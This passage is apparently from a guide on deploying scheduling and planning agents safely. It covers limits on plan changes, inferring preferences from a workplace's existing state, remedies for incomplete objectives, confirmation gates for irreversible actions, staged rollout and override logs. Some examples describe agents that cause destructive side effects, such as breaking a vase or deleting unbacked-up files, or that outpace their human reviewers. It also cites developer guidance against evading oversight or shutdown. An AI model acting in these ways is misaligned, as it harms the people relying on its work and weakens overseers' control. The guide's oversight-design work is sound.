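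People who do badly under the present plan will rightly object that a limit on changes protects it. In Boston, a cap on the number of schools that could change their start times would have preserved much of the advantage that wealthier neighbourhoods had. A limit can also preserve violations, such as the late shifts on the ward that are followed too soon by early ones. The deployer can reduce this problem by not counting corrections of recorded faults towards the limit, so that the solver can make them all at once. The people who carry out the plan should help to list the faults, because whoever drew it up may not see any.

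It also matters which plan the limit is measured from. If each week's plan may differ from the previous week's by one delivery, the depot can move all six deliveries in six weeks without exceeding the limit. A second limit on how far a plan may differ from the last one that somebody examined as a whole stops this drift.

### What the present state of a workplace reveals

People have usually been working in a place for years before an agent arrives, so the way they have left it is evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. In its example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest path. If the robot's reward depends only on reaching the door, it breaks the vase. But the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around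 the room for some time, so she has probably been avoiding it. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the similar example of a house of cards, which someone must have built.

Such evidence can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in ten, and someone careful on one in a hundred. After 30 crossings, the vase would have a 4 per cent chance of surviving the careless person and a 74 per cent chance of surviving the careful one. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact should be about 95 per cent sure that Alice is careful. The carpet provides no such evidence, because it would look the same whether or not Alice was careful.

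The algorithm describes each state s by features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f(s). It also assumes that she usually takes the better action, and does so more reliably when more is at stake. For any weights θ, it can then calculate the probability of the room as the robot finds it, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over every history that ends in s₀

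It adjusts θ to maximize this probability, allowing for any prior assumptions about θ. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the one it was told to pursue.

Shah and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that penalises any departure from the features of the room as the robot found it.

| Situation | Penalty on change | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's shortest path | Avoids it | Avoids it |
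| Toy train running on a track | Breaks the train | Avoids it |
| Train that will need a battery, though the task omits this | Lets it run down | Replaces the battery |
| Apples that Alice has been picking | Does nothing | Picks apples |
| Vase in a place where Alice never walked | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The broken train shows that the way we measure distance from current practice matters. The penalty covered the train's position, and a broken train stays where it is. A hospital could make the same mistake by penalising changes in the number of occupied beds, because a system could keep that number steady by delaying discharges. It is safer to measure distance using only the decisions that planners make.

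The last row matters most for agents. Alice never passed that vase, so its survival gave no clue to her wishes. Likewise, if the old rostering software could not delete anything, the survival of ten years of rosters doesn't show that anybody wanted them. The present state of a workplace is therefore least informative about the powers that an agent has and the old software lacked. (When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it also considered histories that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided breaking it.)

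The researchers call their assumptions unrealistic, and these are far from the conditions in any real depot. The rooms were small grids, the robot knew exactly how each action would change them, and the researchers chose the features by hand. The algorithm also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still tends to learn what to avoid but can miss what to do, because picking only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that Alice doesn't want apples very much. It also can't infer preferences that the world satisfies in spite of human action, such as breathable air. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) developed the approach further in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* and describe this source of information as effectively free.

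A depot can apply this reasoning without using the algorithm. If something has stayed the same for years although people could easily have changed it, an agent should find out why before changing it. A gate that the drivers chain up every evening meets both conditions. Shah and colleagues suggest that when an inferred preference conflicts with Alice's instruction, a robot might tell her about the conflict and ask what she wants, which is more useful than deciding without asking her.

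### Holding the rest still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing an incomplete objective can have bad results, and they also derived two remedies. One is to keep every attribute that the objective omits at its present value. If the objective is the person's true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those values, it equals the true utility in every state the machine is allowed to reach, so any increase in the objective is an equal increase in true utility.

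In their recommendation system, the squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. Suppose it starts with 2 for revenue, 2 for engagement, 9 for diversity and 1 for well-being, a total of 14. If the machine may change only revenue and engagement, it raises each to 3, bringing the total to 16. No attribute gets worse, but well-being stays at 1.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. Combining the two remedies removes the fault in the starting point. In each round, the objective covers the attributes where a little more of the shared resource would add the most and the least utility, and everything else stays fixed. In this example, those are the lowest and highest attributes.

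| Round | The objective covers | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| 1 | Diversity, well-being | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| 2 | Revenue, diversity | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| 3 | Engagement, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The system reaches the best possible total, and no round lowers it.

The machine has to hold constant a large and unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a difficult problem. The proof that the combined method reaches the best outcome also assumes that utility and resource use are smooth functions of the attributes. As the attributes grow, utility must rise at a constant or slowing rate, and resource use at a constant or increasing rate.

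Revising the objective without holding anything fixed requires three other conditions. The machine must not waste what it takes from the omitted attributes. If it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only policy that is safe in the worst case would be to switch it off at once. It must also change the world slowly enough that the objective remains a good guide until the next revision, and it must not interfere with the revisions.

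An agent that makes 500 changes a night and is reviewed every Friday is very unlikely to meet the condition on speed. A practical version of the condition is to let an agent make no more changes between reviews than the reviewer can examine and reverse. The theorem also assumes a person who knows what they value but can't give the machine all of it, whereas a dispatcher who has forgotten a rule can't add it to next week's objective until something reminds them of it.

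### Steps that nobody can undo

Some actions, such as deleting and sending, do their damage before anyone reviews them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter devote 56 of their 205 phone scenarios to catastrophic risks of this kind. A request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. An agent that deletes the largest old files first will free the most space, but it may destroy the only copies of some of them.

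While the rules are incomplete, the deployer can't list every forbidden action. Listing the irreversible actions is much easier, because the deployer can identify them from the agent's tools instead of relying on an expert's memory. The tools should require a person's confirmation for each of these actions. One of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scoring criteria requires the agent to check the backup before deleting a file. A deletion tool can block the deletion until that check has happened, whether or not the agent has understood the rule.

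Constant requests for confirmation wear reviewers out, so they notice fewer mistakes. Suppose a step has probability p of breaking a rule, the reviewer has probability q of noticing, the damage would cost L and the interruption costs c. Asking the reviewer to confirm the step is worthwhile only if pqL > c. For deleting last year's rosters, p might be 0.1 per cent, L £20,000 and c £2. If the reviewer notices half of all mistakes, asking is worth £10. If, after two hundred trivial requests, the reviewer notices only one mistake in twenty, asking is worth £1, which is less than the interruption costs, even though the deletion is as risky as before.

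The best way to reduce the number of questions is to make more actions reversible. Deleted files can stay in a recycling folder for a month, and outgoing messages can wait ten minutes before being sent. When the agent still has to ask, it should state the consequence. "31 of these 214 files have no backup" gives the reviewer a specific risk to consider, unlike "Delete files?"

### Widening the scope

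An agent should start with a list of permitted actions rather than a list of banned ones. Both lists will have omissions, but the agent will refuse any action missing from the permitted list, whereas it can cause an accident by taking one that nobody thought to ban. The refusals also show the deployer which actions to consider adding to the permitted list.

After the agent has performed well for a while, the deployer can raise the distance limit, add a second depot, allow another tool or let the agent run overnight. Changing one of these at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a new problem. Before each stage begins, the deployer should write down the conditions for moving on and for going back, because few people want to discuss what would make them stop after a successful month. The conditions should include difficult days as well as a number of weeks, since ordinary days don't test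 how the agent handles difficult ones.

Going back also requires someone who can still plan without the system. Planners who do this one day a month will keep the skill and produce a fresh human plan to compare with the system's.

Rules change after deployment, so some events should automatically send the system back a stage. A new contract, supplier or machine can make an old rule obsolete, or make one missing from the list start to apply. A new version of the agent's model can have the same effect, since newer versions do not always handle unstated requirements better.

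### Recording overrides

Bouscary and colleagues describe each correction by three items: the day's data, the plan the solver proposed and the plan people used instead. A firm that keeps only the last item loses most of the useful information, because without the day's prices and capacities nobody can later tell why a rule mattered on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. The firm should also ask people for their reason when they make the correction, as Microsoft did on its rack-placement form, and accept "Don't know" as an answer.

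An agent's log should include the requests people refused and the actions they later reversed. It should also show which plans somebody examined and which went through unread.

The log supplies data for learning rules and also shows when rules change. If planners begin to override a rule they have followed for years, the rule may have expired. If a new reason appears several times in a month, it may reflect a new rule. Each rule should have an owner and a review date, which would probably have exposed the expired minimum order much earlier.

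Logging overrides can also discourage planners from making them. Planners who expect managers to count overrides against them will accept bad plans, or fix them by telephone, which leaves no record in any system. Managers who want honest reasons should not judge planners by how many overrides they make.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its models, tells Claude to attend to "background desiderata". These are unstated standards that a response should meet, and users might not mention them even when describing their goals. For example, a programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", ask when something is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked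 to take them. But the constitution also counts unnecessary check-ins during simple agentic tasks as a fault.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and follow relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written for an earlier version, expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully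 controlling real-world side effects.

Both companies also tell their models not to undermine human oversight, and Anthropic ranks this above being helpful. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under OpenAI's new Model Spec, models should stay open to correction, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Staged deployment depends on this because people must be able to stop an agent to send it back a stage.

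These documents describe what the companies want, but the models don't always comply. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Unwritten constraints often create difficult cases, because an instruction can look clear even when a rule is missing.

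Even a model that followed all this guidance would not know the rules specific to one workplace, such as which nurses to keep apart. The deployer has to tell the agent where the records are, whom to ask and which actions need approval. The deployer should also tell it that access to a tool is not permission to use it for everything.

### Checks for an assessor

Someone judging a deployment can ask for the evidence in this table. A warning sign is a reason to look further and does not prove that a rule is missing.

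| Check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trial without acting | Both sets of plans, with the planners' comments on the differences | Planners saw the system's plan before making their own |
| Distance from current practice | The limit, the way the team measures it and the date of the reference plan | The only reference is last week's plan |
| Faults in current practice | A list made with the people who carry out the plan | The list is empty |
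| Irreversible steps | A list based on the agent's tools, and a test that tries to skip a confirmation | The only safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions |
| Quality of confirmations | Requests per reviewer per day, and the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch | Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds |
| Stages | Written conditions for widening the scope and for going back | Nobody can name an event that would reverse a stage |
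| Manual fallback | The latest plan that somebody made without the system | The last person who could do it has left |
| Override log | Ten recent entries with the data, both plans and the reason | Most reasons are blank or "other" |
| Changes since launch | New rules, prices, tools and model versions, and what the team retested after each | The list of rules still has its launch date |
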